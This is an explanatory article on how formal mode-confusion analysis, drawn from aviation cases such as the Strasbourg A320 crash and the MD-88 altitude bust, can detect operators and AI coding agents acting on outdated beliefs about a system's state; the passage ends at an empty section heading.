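# Can formal mode-confusion analysis detect when an agent acts on an outdated belief about its system?

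## What is mode confusion, and what is an outdated belief?

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the condition a machine is in and the condition its operator believes it is in. Aviation psychologists began to study it in the early 1990s, when pilots were losing track of the many interacting autopilot settings in new airliners. Computer scientists later described both the machine and the operator's picture of it in a form that a program can search for disagreements. The operator is whoever acts on the machine, such as a pilot, a nurse, or an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools over many steps). One cause of mode confusion is an outdated belief, which is a belief about the system's state that was true when the operator formed it but has since become false.

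### Modes and mental models

A mode is a state of a machine that changes what the same action does. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. A viewer presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the television turns off because the remote was in TV mode. The button worked and the viewer's aim was sensible, but the viewer was wrong about the mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats such errors as a joint breakdown of user and device, because they require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device on which the same input has different effects.

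In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) count two conditions of a machine as separate modes only if the machine may behave differently from then on in a way that matters for safety. For a remote control, one can replace "matters for safety" with "matters to the viewer". A remote with its backlight on is then in the same mode as one with its backlight off, provided every button still does the same thing.

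Engineers describe modes with a state machine, which is a list of states and the rules for which events move the system from one state to another. Suppose the remote has two states, TV and DVD, and three buttons. Holding the DVD button for two seconds puts it in the DVD state, and holding the TV button puts it in the TV state. A short tap on either button does nothing. The power button turns the selected device on or off without changing the state. This state machine is the machine model, which describes what the system really does.

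The mental model is a second state machine, which describes what the operator expects the system to do. Bredereke and Lankenau report that people's mental models of technical devices appear to rest on rules like those of a state machine. They also concede that one person's model is hard to extract and changes as the person learns and forgets. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) accepts a plausible model, drawn from training material for instance, in place of any particular operator's, because the aim is to find designs that invite error.

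An operator has an automation surprise when the machine does something that their mental model ruled out. The surprise can come well after the confusion began. In a small example from Bredereke and Lankenau, the machine and the user's model diverge at the second input but give the same output at the third, so the user has no sign of the error until the two visibly differ at the fourth.

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a stated property. To apply it here, analysts combine the two state machines into one model, in which each state pairs the actual state with the believed state. The remote has four such pairs, and two of them are mismatches. If the search reaches a mismatch, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of events that leads there. Rushby, who tried the method on an altitude error from an MD-88 flight simulator,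 compares it with the usual practice of putting test pilots in a simulator. Test pilots represent line pilots far better than any state machine does, but a test programme can include only a limited number of flights, which cover a small fraction of the possible interactions between crew and autopilot. The search covers all of these interactions, but with a much cruder model of the pilot. Rushby recommends using it in addition to experiments with people.

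### The accident near Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The autopilot had two descent modes, one for a vertical speed in feet per minute and one for a flight path angle in degrees. Pilots used the same knob and display window for both. The captain had worked out an angle of 3.3 degrees, which meant a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft came down at 3,300. Bredereke and Lankenau write that the display read "3.3", but according to *Airbus A320-111*, a page in the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident library, it would have shown "-3.3" in angle mode and "-33" in vertical speed mode. The crew would then have had to tell the modes apart by a decimal point and a small mode label. Mode confusion is the probable cause. In its *Official Report into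 the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the Commission of Investigation rated a misunderstanding about the descent mode, or a slip in setting the number, "quite probable" and a fault in the control unit "very improbable", but could not establish either for certain. Aircraft displays later changed to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

### Wrong rules and wrong current state

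Two different faults can put an operator in the wrong mode, and they look the same to an observer. Both can happen with the remote control when it starts in TV mode with the television on and the viewer wants to start the DVD player.

| Fault | Event | Actual mode | Believed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rules | The viewer taps the DVD button, not knowing that it needs two seconds | TV | DVD |
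| | The viewer presses power, and the television goes off | TV | DVD |
| Wrong current state | The viewer holds the DVD button for two seconds | DVD | DVD |
| | The viewer leaves the room, and someone else holds the TV button | TV | DVD |
| | The viewer comes back and presses power, and the television goes off | TV | DVD |

The viewer who tapped the button has a faulty mental model. The belief that the remote was in DVD mode was false from the start, and the viewer will make the same mistake every time until they learn about the two seconds. The viewer who left the room has a correct mental model but an outdated belief about the current mode, which was true until somebody changed the mode out of sight. A change in the machine that the operator cannot see is an unobserved event.

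The two problems also need different fixes. A better manual would help the viewer who tapped the button but not the other viewer, who needs a light on the remote that shows its mode, or the habit of checking before pressing. Bredereke and Lankenau make the same distinction in their design advice. They recommend documenting the machine's behaviour completely and rigorously to prevent wrong knowledge. For missed events, they recommend checking that the user can perceive every event that matters for safety, and adding a signal where the user cannot.

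They list four causes of mode confusion. The first two are wrong knowledge and faulty observation. Observation can fail because an event is out of sight, or because a distracted or overloaded user hears a signal but doesn't take it in. A user may also simplify correct knowledge and leave out something that matters, or have a correct model but make a slip in working through it, such as a lapse of memory.

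Under this scheme, Strasbourg looks like a lapse or a slip rather than an outdated belief. The Commission of Investigation found that the autopilot almost certainly stayed in vertical speed mode from the final turn to the impact. If the captain believed it was in angle mode, that belief was never true. The Commission's first hypothesis was that the captain forgot to change the mode, forgot that vertical speed mode was paired with the heading mode then in use, or pressed an identical button nearby.

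Wrong rules and unseen changes can also combine. Suppose the remote went back to TV mode by itself after ten minutes. A viewer who did not know about the timer would start with a true belief about the mode, which would become false when the remote switched. That belief is also outdated, but here a manual that explained the timer would help.

The Commission's report gives a good reason not to blame outdated beliefs on carelessness. Nobody can operate a system in real time without trusting it to behave as expected between checks, because the alternative is to check every process infinitely often. Every operator therefore acts on readings of some age and has to decide how long to rely on each one before checking again. Operators who trust too much can lose track of the system's true state, while those who trust too little are overloaded with checking.

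An outdated belief causes harm because the operator holds it as a definite fact. A viewer who knows that other people use the remote can avoid this by coming back into the room believing "TV or DVD, I can't tell which" and looking before pressing a button. Bredereke and Lankenau make the general point that confusion from faulty observation disappears once users know the limits of their own senses. They consider this a weak remedy, because a user who has to track several possible states at once soon runs out of mental capacity.

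### How an AI agent comes to hold a belief about its system

A pilot can glance at an instrument, feel the aircraft pitch or hear an alarm. A language model takes in and produces text, and everything else depends on the harness, the software that feeds an AI agent its text and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, says the harness includes file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a loop in which the model evaluates the request, calls tools, receives the results and repeats. For such an agent, "belief" can mean the system state that its actions assume.

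*When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* (Rapoport, 2026), a study from the security company Backslash, explains how a coding agent's information can become outdated. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness sends it the accumulated record each time. That record contains the files the agent has read, the output of its commands, and its working directory. Each entry captures one moment and is not updated, so if a file changes after the agent reads it, the old text stays in the record. In long sessions, Claude Code also removes information from the record. It first clears older tool results and then, if it needs more room, replaces the conversation with a summary.

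Some harness text includes a warning that it may become outdated. At the start of a conversation, Claude Code gives the agent the code repository's status with a note that it is "a snapshot in time, and will not update during the conversation" (reproduced in brewpirate's unofficial guide, *Context Management*). Rapoport describes a check in Claude Code that stops the agent from writing to a file that has changed since the agent read it, and prompts it to reread the file. In effect, the check turns an unobserved event into an observed one. It covers only that case. If the agent copies a password from one file into another, no check compares the copy with the source.

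An agent can have either fault from the remote control example. Suppose a configuration file decides which database a cleanup script empties. An agent that thinks the script always empties the test database is wrong about the rules. An agent that knows about the file, but read it before somebody changed it, understands the rules and is wrong about the current state. More training or fuller documentation might correct the first agent, but the second needs to read the file again.

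### Mistaking the context

Context misattribution means mistaking one setting for another. The standard example in software is confusing staging, a copy of a system where engineers test changes, with production, the live system that customers use. The same command deletes test data in staging and customers' records in production, so the environment is a mode, and an agent that mistakes it is in mode confusion.

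Rapoport's main example works this way, with a development database in place of staging. One line in a configuration file determines which database a reset script will empty. The agent reads the line when it is set to the development database. Then someone switches the project to its release branch, a parallel version of the code in which the same line is set to production, and the agent isn't notified. When asked to clear out the test data, the agent runs the script. In Rapoport's tests, both models sometimes emptied the production database. The script's name doesn't change after the switch, so a person who approves the command by its name can't see the danger any better than the agent can.

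Context misattribution and outdated belief overlap, but each can occur without the other. An agent may mistake a real network for a simulated one from its first step, in which case its belief was never true and so is not outdated. Many outdated beliefs don't concern context, for instance when an agent writes an access key into a script, unaware that the owner has replaced it.

In Rapoport's example, the agent could believe it was working in development when it was actually working in production. This dangerous combination was possible as soon as the two versions of that line existed, even if nobody ran the script. The same is true of a remote control that is in TV mode while its owner believes it is in DVD mode. Can an analyst find such states, and the events that lead to them, before anyone acts in them?

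## How does a model checker find a mode confusion?

Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, used the MD-88 altitude error to show that model checking can find mode confusions in advance. His model has only three variables, so a reader can follow the search by hand.

### The altitude error in the simulator

Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, reported the error from a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

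The first is the pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets. In airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate maintains a chosen airspeed, and in altitude hold mode it stays level.

The second is the capture, which the pilot arms to make the aircraft level off at a chosen altitude. Without a capture, an aircraft climbing in vertical speed or airspeed mode keeps climbing indefinitely. To level off smoothly, the autopilot has a fourth pitch mode, altitude capture, which it enters automatically when the aircraft gets close to the chosen altitude. Entering this mode disarms the capture, and from then on the pitch mode alone levels the aircraft.

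The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet.

| Moment | Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2,100 feet | The captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Yes |
| Passing 4,000 feet | The captain presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Yes |
| Three seconds later | The autopilot starts to level off | Altitude capture | No |
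| A tenth of a second later | The captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | No |

Turning the wheel took the autopilot out of altitude capture mode. Since the autopilot had already disarmed the capture, nothing was left to stop the climb. The only sign of this vulnerable state was a small display window that had changed from "ALT" to blank. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding. The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and the captain had then cancelled it.

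Palmer called this the "kill-the-capture bust". "Bust" is pilots' slang for flying through an assigned altitude. Aviation Today describes a very similar problem on real aircraft of the MD-80 family, which includes the MD-88. Pilots who adjusted the vertical speed to smooth their arrival at an altitude accidentally removed the altitude target, which caused a number of busts when the type entered service.

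### Writing down the autopilot and the pilot

Rushby wrote the model for Murphi, a search program from David Dill's group at Stanford University. The analyst gives Murphi some variables, a starting state and a set of rules that change the variables. Two variables describe the autopilot:

- `pitch_mode` is `vert_speed`, `ias` (airspeed), `alt_hold` or `alt_cap` (altitude capture).
- `capture_armed` is true or false.

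The third variable, `ideal_capture`, records whether the pilot believes the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In the pilot's simple mental model, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. The pilot also expects an armed capture to stay on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off.

This mental model omits altitude capture mode. Rushby does not count the omission as a fault in itself, because a good mental model leaves out what the pilot doesn't need. A pilot might know the mode exists and regard it as merely the autopilot's way of carrying out the capture.

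Six rules change the variables. Four are pilot actions, and the other two, "near" and "arrived", are events in the flight.

| Rule | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Select vertical speed | `pitch_mode` becomes `vert_speed` | None |
| Select airspeed | `pitch_mode` becomes `ias` | None |
| Select altitude hold | `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold` | None |
| Press the capture button | `capture_armed` flips | `ideal_capture` flips |
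| Near | If `capture_armed` is true, it becomes false and `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_cap` | None |
| Arrived | If `capture_armed` is true or `pitch_mode` is `alt_cap`, then `capture_armed` becomes false and `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold` | `ideal_capture` becomes false |

The two right-hand columns are the machine model and the mental model. Run together, they form the composite model, which Murphi searches.

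The model contains no altitudes, speeds or dials. Any rule can fire at any time, so the aircraft can "arrive" before it is "near", which is physically impossible. Rushby left out physical constraints on purpose. Omitting them can only add behaviours, so if this model never reaches a mismatch, a more constrained one won't either. The extra behaviours occasionally cause a false alarm, and the analyst adds detail only when that happens.

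The last ingredient is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the search can reach:

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

The condition is that the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when it is going to. The right-hand side has two parts because the autopilot is set to level off either when the capture is armed or when altitude capture mode is already flying the manoeuvre. If Rushby had compared the pilot's belief with `capture_armed` alone, Murphi would have reported a mismatch every time an aircraft began a normal level-off.

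An analyst could also try to write the pilot's expectation as a logical formula. Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had analysed the same case by hand and described the pilot as expecting that arming the capture would eventually lead to reaching and holding the altitude. Rushby found this hard to use as a formula. The formula needs an exception for a pilot who disarms the capture, which the usual logics do not express easily. It also refers to altitude, so the model would need some physics of climbing. If the mental model is written as a second state machine instead, disarming is another press of the button, and the invariant compares only modes.

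### The first counterexample

Murphi starts from the initial state and fires the rules in every possible order. Rushby (2001) explains in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* that Murphi backtracks to try different sequences and checks the invariant in each state it reaches. It stops at the first violation and prints the events that led there.

The search begins in vertical speed mode with no capture armed and none expected. From here "near" and "arrived" change nothing, and selecting another pitch mode leaves the belief correct. Pressing the capture button opens up the part of the model where the trouble is. Murphi returned this counterexample:

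| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | Will the aircraft level off? | `ideal_capture` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `vert_speed` | False | No | False |
| The pilot presses the capture button | `vert_speed` | True | Yes | True |
| The aircraft gets near the altitude | `alt_cap` | False | Yes | True |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | `vert_speed` | False | No | True |

In the last row, the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, but it won't. Murphi stopped at this mismatch, before the aircraft in the model had flown through the altitude where the pilot expected it to level off. The search took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary desktop processor of the late 1990s.

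These are the events that surprised the captain, except for pressing the airspeed button, which turned out to be irrelevant. Palmer also built a Murphi model of the pilot, autopilot and aircraft. In *Murphi busts an altitude* (Palmer, 1999), the check failed on the same sequence of human and machine events that the simulator had recorded.

The pilot's belief in this trace is outdated. It was true when the pilot armed the capture and while the autopilot was levelling off, but it became false when the pilot selected vertical speed. The pilot's mental model also contains a wrong rule, that a change of pitch mode never cancels a capture. Not knowing a rule also led to an outdated belief in the remote control example, but there a timer switched the remote back to TV mode, whereas here the pilot triggered the change.

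### Three repairs

Leveson and Palmer had found the trap by checking a written specification of the autopilot against a list of error-prone design features. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude. In Rushby's version of their change, "near" switches the pitch mode but no longer disarms the capture, which stays armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold.

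This removes the original problem. A pilot who selects vertical speed during the level-off still has an armed capture, and the aircraft will still stop at the chosen altitude. But Murphi found a second counterexample, which takes only two steps:

1. The pilot presses the capture button.
2. The pilot selects altitude hold.

Entering altitude hold now disarms the capture, but the pilot still believes it is armed. Suppose a pilot climbing to 5,000 feet levels off for a while at 3,000 and then selects vertical speed to resume the climb. The pilot expects the aircraft to level off at 5,000 feet, but it has no limit set.

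Rushby found the same problem in Leveson and Palmer's own specification, although their manual review had not reported it. They had warned that the repair might interfere with other goals of the autopilot, and that it might need an added delay or margin to stop the autopilot switching rapidly between pitch modes.

A designer could remove the second mismatch by changing the autopilot, the mental model or both. Rushby chose the autopilot, and decided that altitude hold should suspend the capture without cancelling it, so that the limit applies again when the pilot resumes the climb. That meant undoing the change to the altitude hold rule. Murphi then found a third counterexample:

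1. The pilot presses the capture button.
2. The aircraft gets near the altitude and enters altitude capture mode.
3. The pilot presses the capture button again, meaning to cancel.

The second press disarms the capture, and the pilot expects to keep climbing. But the aircraft is still in altitude capture mode, so it levels off. This is the reverse of the two earlier cases, in which the pilot expected a limit that was missing. The original design had a fault at the same point, since a press during the level-off would arm the capture again while the pilot believed it had been cancelled. Murphi had not reported this fault in the first run because it stops at the first violation it finds.

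Rushby thought the best solution was not obvious and chose a simple one. He made the autopilot ignore the capture button during altitude capture mode. With this change, Murphi explored 7 states and fired 41 rules in 0.23 seconds, and reported no error.

Vertical speed, airspeed and altitude hold modes can each occur with or without an armed capture, which gives six states. Altitude capture mode occurs only with an armed capture, which adds a seventh. The pilot's belief is correct in all seven. Six rules in seven states would give 42 firings, but the button rule can't fire in altitude capture mode, which leaves 41.

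In the last repair, Rushby blocked the whole button rule, including the half that changes the pilot's belief. The final model therefore assumes the pilot knows that the button does nothing during a level-off. A pilot who didn't know this would press it, believe the capture was cancelled, and be in the same mismatch as before. The passing result therefore depends on training or a display that makes it obvious the button is disabled.

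### A forgetful pilot and an indicator light

So far, the modeled pilot has had a perfect memory. Rushby next added a rule called "whoops", which was Dill's idea. The rule flips `ideal_capture` without changing the autopilot, so a pilot who believed the capture was on now believes it is off, or the reverse. Nothing determines when the flip happens, so Murphi tries it in every state it reaches, rather than sampling at random or estimating how often pilots forget.

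The invariant fails immediately with no other change, because a single lapse in the starting state is enough to make the pilot's belief false. To help the pilot, Rushby assumed there is a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and that the pilot checks it before each action. In the model, each of the four pilot rules now begins by copying `capture_armed` into `ideal_capture`.

The invariant still fails, because a pilot who has just forgotten has a false belief until the next look at the light. No design could pass this test unless the operator never forgot anything. Rushby therefore required the belief to match the machine only immediately after each pilot action, rather than in every state, because the purpose of the belief is to let the pilot predict what an action will do.

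Suppose the capture is armed and the pilot forgets that it is. As the aircraft nears its target altitude, the belief is still false, but the pilot has not acted on it. When the pilot reaches for the vertical speed wheel, the light corrects the belief first, and afterwards the pilot correctly expects the aircraft to level off. Murphi reported no errors under the new check, provided the capture button still had no effect during a level-off. Each of the seven autopilot states can now occur with either belief, so the model has 14 states, the most of any in the study. No run took more than a quarter of a second.

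Rushby concluded that the design would not surprise a forgetful pilot who follows the light, or a pilot who never forgets. This conclusion has two gaps when applied to outdated beliefs.

A pilot can also rely on a belief by doing nothing. If the capture is off and the pilot misremembers it as on, the pilot will wait for a level-off that never comes, and a check that runs only after pilot actions will not detect the error. Rushby tried a further check that covers this case, which requires the autopilot to be in altitude hold whenever the aircraft reaches the altitude and the pilot believes the capture has just finished. The final design passes that check only if the "whoops" rule never fires, because the light doesn't help a pilot who sees no reason to act and so never looks at it.

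The second gap is that each pilot rule reads the light and performs the action in a single step, so nothing can change in between. In the simulator, the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the display window went blank. If one applies the light and the new check to the original autopilot, the captain's sequence passes. The light goes out as the level-off begins, the pilot in the model registers this, and after the pilot selects vertical speed, neither the pilot's mental model nor the autopilot has a capture. The model leaves out the delay between looking and acting, during which a correct reading can go out of date.

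### What the method assumes

The analyst assumes the pilot's mental model rather than measuring it. The model can come from training material or, as Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) note in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, from a plain requirement, such as that a button should work as a toggle. In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby (2001) defends assuming a model, arguing that most of the automation surprises in the literature come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. If that is right, the choice of model matters little, because any reasonable one will expose the fault.

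Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, credit the approach with describing and predicting the MD-88 conflict, but see a serious limit in its need for assumptions about the crew's imperfect knowledge. There is evidence that such knowledge varies a good deal. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event, so one assumed mental model cannot represent all of these pilots.

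This matters more for a passing result than for a counterexample. A counterexample is a specific sequence of events, which an analyst can run in a simulator to see whether it confuses real pilots. A pass applies only to operators who hold the mental model that the analyst wrote down. Rushby describes the work as refutation, meaning a search for faults, and does not offer it as proof that a design is safe. The method also does not account for a pilot who struggles to recall the right mental model or has too much to attend to.

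The MD-88 case is also weak evidence that the method can predict flaws. Rushby knew about the altitude error when he wrote the model, so the first counterexample reproduced a known flaw. In 2001 he wrote that he and his colleagues had so far tested the approach on known flaws in existing autopilots, and that the exciting opportunity was to predict such flaws during design. The second counterexample is better evidence, because it exposed a problem in a proposed repair that two specialists had reviewed by hand. But the repair existed only on paper, so nobody could say whether it would have misled a crew.

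Rushby also did not check the machine model against the aircraft, since his purpose was to explain the method. He writes "I have no idea" about whether the specification matches the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. He says the same about what a real aircraft does when a pilot selects altitude hold with the capture armed, as in the second counterexample. The simulator recording supports the first counterexample, but someone would have to try the other two sequences on the real autopilot to check them.

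## What counts as a mismatch between belief and machine?

Rushby's invariant flagged a state if the pilot expected a level-off that was not coming, or did not expect one that was. Some other researchers compare what the operator knows with what the task requires, some compare what the operator perceives with what the operator expects, and some leave the operator's beliefs out of the analysis. A design can pass under one of these definitions and fail under another. The definitions also differ in whether they cover an operator who knows the rules and is wrong only about the current state.

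### What the task requires the operator to know

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's method starts from the operator's task. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) describes a machine with five states. When the operator presses a button in state 1, the machine moves to state 2 or state 3, depending on a condition. It then moves on automatically and always ends in state 5. If the task is only to reach state 5, the operator can ignore the condition. If the task is to reach state 5 by way of state 3, the operator needs both a rule that mentions the condition and a display that shows whether it currently holds.

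Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, express the task by dividing the machine's states into specification classes, which are sets of states that the task does not require the operator to tell apart. The operator must know which class the machine is in and which class it will enter next, but not the exact state. Rushby's invariant fits this scheme with two classes, the states from which the aircraft will level off and those from which it won't.

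The main example is a vehicle transmission with eight states. The driver pushes a lever up or down to change between low, medium and high speed. Within each speed, the transmission shifts automatically between torque levels, which gives the states L1, L2, L3, M1, M2, H1, H2 and H3. The three speeds are the specification classes, so a driver in high speed doesn't need to know whether the transmission is in H1 or H3.

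At low speed, pushing the lever up from L1 or L2 leads to medium speed, but pushing it up from L3 leads to high speed. A driver whose display shows only "low" therefore cannot predict what the lever will do. Heymann and Degani test a second display, which also reports the automatic shifts and divides low speed into Low-1 and Low-2.

To check such a display, they sort the machine's events by what the operator sees:

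- The display shows an observed event individually.
- The display shows a masked event only as one of a group, so the operator learns that something in the group happened but not which event it was.
- The display does not show an unobserved event at all, and the operator's mental model does not contain it.

These categories determine how the composite model moves. An observed event moves both the machine and the mental model. A masked event also moves both, but the mental model follows one rule for all events in the group. An unobserved event moves only the machine, taking the pair (q, p) to (q′, p), where q is the machine's state and p is the mental model's. Heymann and Degani call this way of combining the two models masked synchronous composition.

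With the second display, the transmission needs only two events to reach a mismatch:

| Event | Transmission | Mental model | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L1 | Low-1 | Yes |
| The transmission shifts up automatically | L2 | Low-2 | Yes |
| The driver pushes the lever up | M1 | High | No |

The last pair is an error state, meaning that the mental model indicates a different specification class from the one the machine is in. The driver saw every event but still reached the wrong conclusion, because in the mental model the lever leads to high speed after one automatic shift, while the transmission needs two.

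In an error state, the operator may believe the machine is either safer or more dangerous than it is. Degani and colleagues describe another machine in which state 4 is a danger zone and the other three states are safe. Pressing one button moves the machine from state 1 to state 2, and pressing it again moves the machine to state 4. An operator who thinks the button is always safe won't know after two presses that the machine is in the danger zone. An operator who thinks it is always dangerous will believe after one press that the machine is in the danger zone, when it is still safe. Both are error states, although the second operator's mistake is more likely to waste time than to hurt anyone.

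A blocking state is a pair in which the machine can make a displayed change that the mental model has no rule for. If the transmission's display showed automatic shifts in high speed but the manual didn't mention them, the driver wouldn't know what the display meant. In later work, Heymann and Degani added the augmenting state, in which the mental model contains a change that the machine cannot make. In Rushby's final MD-88 design, a pilot who didn't know that the capture button does nothing during a level-off would be in an augmenting state.

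A general condition underlies these labels. Because some events are masked or unobserved, several machine histories can produce the same sequence of displayed events. Heymann and Degani require all those histories to end in states of the same specification class. If they don't, an operator who sees that sequence cannot work out which class the machine is in, however carefully they watch.

The same reasoning gives the least information a display must show. A display can show two states as one if they belong to the same class and every sequence of events possible from both takes them to states that share a class. H1, H2 and H3 meet this test, as do M1 and M2. L1 and L2 fail, although the lever takes both to medium speed. One automatic shift turns L1 into L2 and L2 into L3, and the lever has different effects in L2 and L3.

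An algorithm can find such pairs by marking every pair of states from different classes, then repeatedly marking any pair that a single event takes to a marked pair. Two states can share a label if their pair remains unmarked. For the transmission, the resulting display has five modes: L1, L2, L3, medium and high. Three modes are too few, and eight would make the driver keep track of distinctions that don't matter.

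This definition covers some outdated beliefs. If someone else holds down the remote's TV button without the viewer seeing, that unobserved event takes the composite model from (DVD, DVD) to (TV, DVD), which is an error state.

The formal definition of a mismatch does not cover a displayed event that the operator fails to take in. Degani and colleagues give an example from an airliner's autopilot. In a mode called Change Level, the pilot can reset the target altitude to any value and the aircraft will still level off there. Near the target, the autopilot switches automatically to a capture mode. If the pilot resets the altitude after that, the autopilot goes into vertical speed mode, and the aircraft may not level off, depending on the new value. The researchers find no formal discrepancy between this response and the training manual, but warn that the pilot may not anticipate the change.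 The composite model assumes that the pilot registers each displayed event as it happens. A pilot who last looked at the display just before the switch may know the right rules but have an outdated belief about the mode, and the analysis will not flag it.

### What the operator perceives and expects

Bredereke and Lankenau compare behaviour instead of states. Operators cannot see a machine's internal state, so the definitions describe both the machine and the mental model entirely through events. Bredereke and Lankenau applied these definitions to a wheelchair robot.

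A trace is a sequence of events that a system can perform. A refusal set is a set of events that the system may refuse after a given trace. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a refusal set that can follow it. The word does not imply that anything has broken. A system P is a failures refinement of a specification S, written `S ⊑F P`, if and only if:

`traces(P) ⊆ traces(S)` and `failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)`

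P is the machine as the operator perceives it, and S is what the operator expects. In words, the condition is that P does nothing S rules out and refuses events only where S allows it to.

Bredereke and Lankenau's telephone example shows why both conditions are needed. After dialling, the caller expects either the tone that means the other phone is ringing or the busy tone. If their own phone rings instead, it has performed a trace that the caller's model does not contain, so the first condition fails. If the phone stays silent, the first condition holds, because dialling was expected and nothing unexpected followed. The second condition fails, because the phone has refused both tones, and the caller's model allows it to refuse either one but not both at once.

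The full definition has three pairs of ingredients:

| In the world | In the operator's mind |
|---|---|
| `REQ`, the machine's behaviour in its environment | `REQᴹ`, the mental model of that behaviour |
| `SENSE`, the way events reach the operator's mind | `SENSEᴹ`, what the operator believes about their own senses |
| `A_R`, a simplification of `REQ` to what matters for safety | `A_M`, the operator's own simplification of `REQᴹ` |

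`SENSE` can lose or delay events, such as when noise covers a signal tone. The simplifications merge events whose differences don't matter. For example, *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) treats all wheelchair speeds above 80 centimetres per second as the same event, "fast".

With the subscript SAFE marking the simplified versions, a mode confusion occurs if and only if:

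`SENSEᴹ_SAFE(REQᴹ_SAFE) ⋢F SENSE_SAFE(REQ_SAFE)`

The left-hand side is what the operator expects and the right-hand side is what they perceive. The crossed-out symbol means the perceived behaviour is not a failures refinement of the expected behaviour. The same formula without the subscripts defines an automation surprise, so a mode confusion is an automation surprise that matters for safety.

In their example of a delayed surprise, the machine has four modes and the mental model has three. Both accept the inputs a and b, and respond with x, y or z:

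| Input | Machine's output | Expected output | Relation between machine and mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | x | They agree |
| b | y | y | The machine enters the mode that the mental model lacks |
| a | z | z | They disagree, but the outputs match |
| a | z | x | The operator is surprised |

If the second input had been a instead of b, all four outputs would have matched. So an operator who rarely uses b could use this machine for a long time without learning that their mental model is incomplete.

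A check for error states would report this problem at the second input, provided the analyst had put the missing mode and the mode the operator expects in different specification classes. A refinement check reports it at the fourth input, where the machine does something unexpected. Bredereke and Lankenau define modes by future behaviour, so they still count the machine and the mental model as being in different modes from the second input onward.

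The two definitions also differ on operators who know they are uncertain. Bredereke and Lankenau report that the other researchers who use model checkers require the machine and the mental model to be equivalent. They consider this too strict, because an operator who knows that either of two things could happen will not be surprised by either. They suspect that the requirement comes from the tools, most of which cannot check failures refinement.

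An operator can avoid surprise and still be unable to do the task. A viewer who believes the remote is in "TV or DVD" mode is not surprised when the television goes off, yet can't reliably start the DVD player. In the extreme case, an operator who thought anything might happen would never be surprised but could hardly use the machine. Heymann and Degani's condition excludes such operators because it requires an operator to know the specification class.

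### Where an outdated belief fits in the Bremen definitions

Bredereke and Lankenau list four causes of mode confusion, each corresponding to a place where the comparison can fail. Wrong knowledge makes `REQᴹ` differ from `REQ`, careless simplification makes `A_M` differ from `A_R`, and faulty observation makes `SENSEᴹ` differ from `SENSE`. The fourth cause has no symbol of its own, because it is a slip the operator makes in working through a correct mental model.

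An outdated belief caused by an unseen change is a case of faulty observation. In the remote control example, `SENSE` removes the event in which someone else holds the TV button, so to the viewer, pressing power after selecting DVD sometimes starts the player and sometimes turns off the television. A viewer who knows that changes can happen out of sight has a `SENSEᴹ` that also removes the event, so they expect both outcomes and the refinement holds. If the viewer assumes they see every change, they expect only the player to start, and the refinement fails. The viewer understands how the remote works in both cases, so the formula can distinguish correct knowledge of the rules from a wrong belief about the current state, which a simple comparison of machine and mental model does not do.

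The automated check does not use this part of the definition. In their earlier paper, Bredereke and Lankenau write that mode confusion is inevitable if the senses lose events. They therefore first make sure that every relevant event in the environment corresponds to exactly one event in the operator's mind. Then they merge the senses into the description of the machine, and only then run the model checker. An analyst following this procedure would find the unseen button press during the preliminary review. The search assumes that the operator perceives every relevant event.

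Forgetting also needs separate treatment because the definition assumes that the operator's simplified mental model stays the same over time. Bredereke and Lankenau note that people rebuild this model whenever they need it, and have to remember the current mode to do so. Someone who remembers wrongly starts the right model in the wrong mode. The definition counts this as a mode confusion, but the analyst has to make a new comparison from that starting point, since the original comparison began with the mental model and the machine in agreement.

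### Commands and observations

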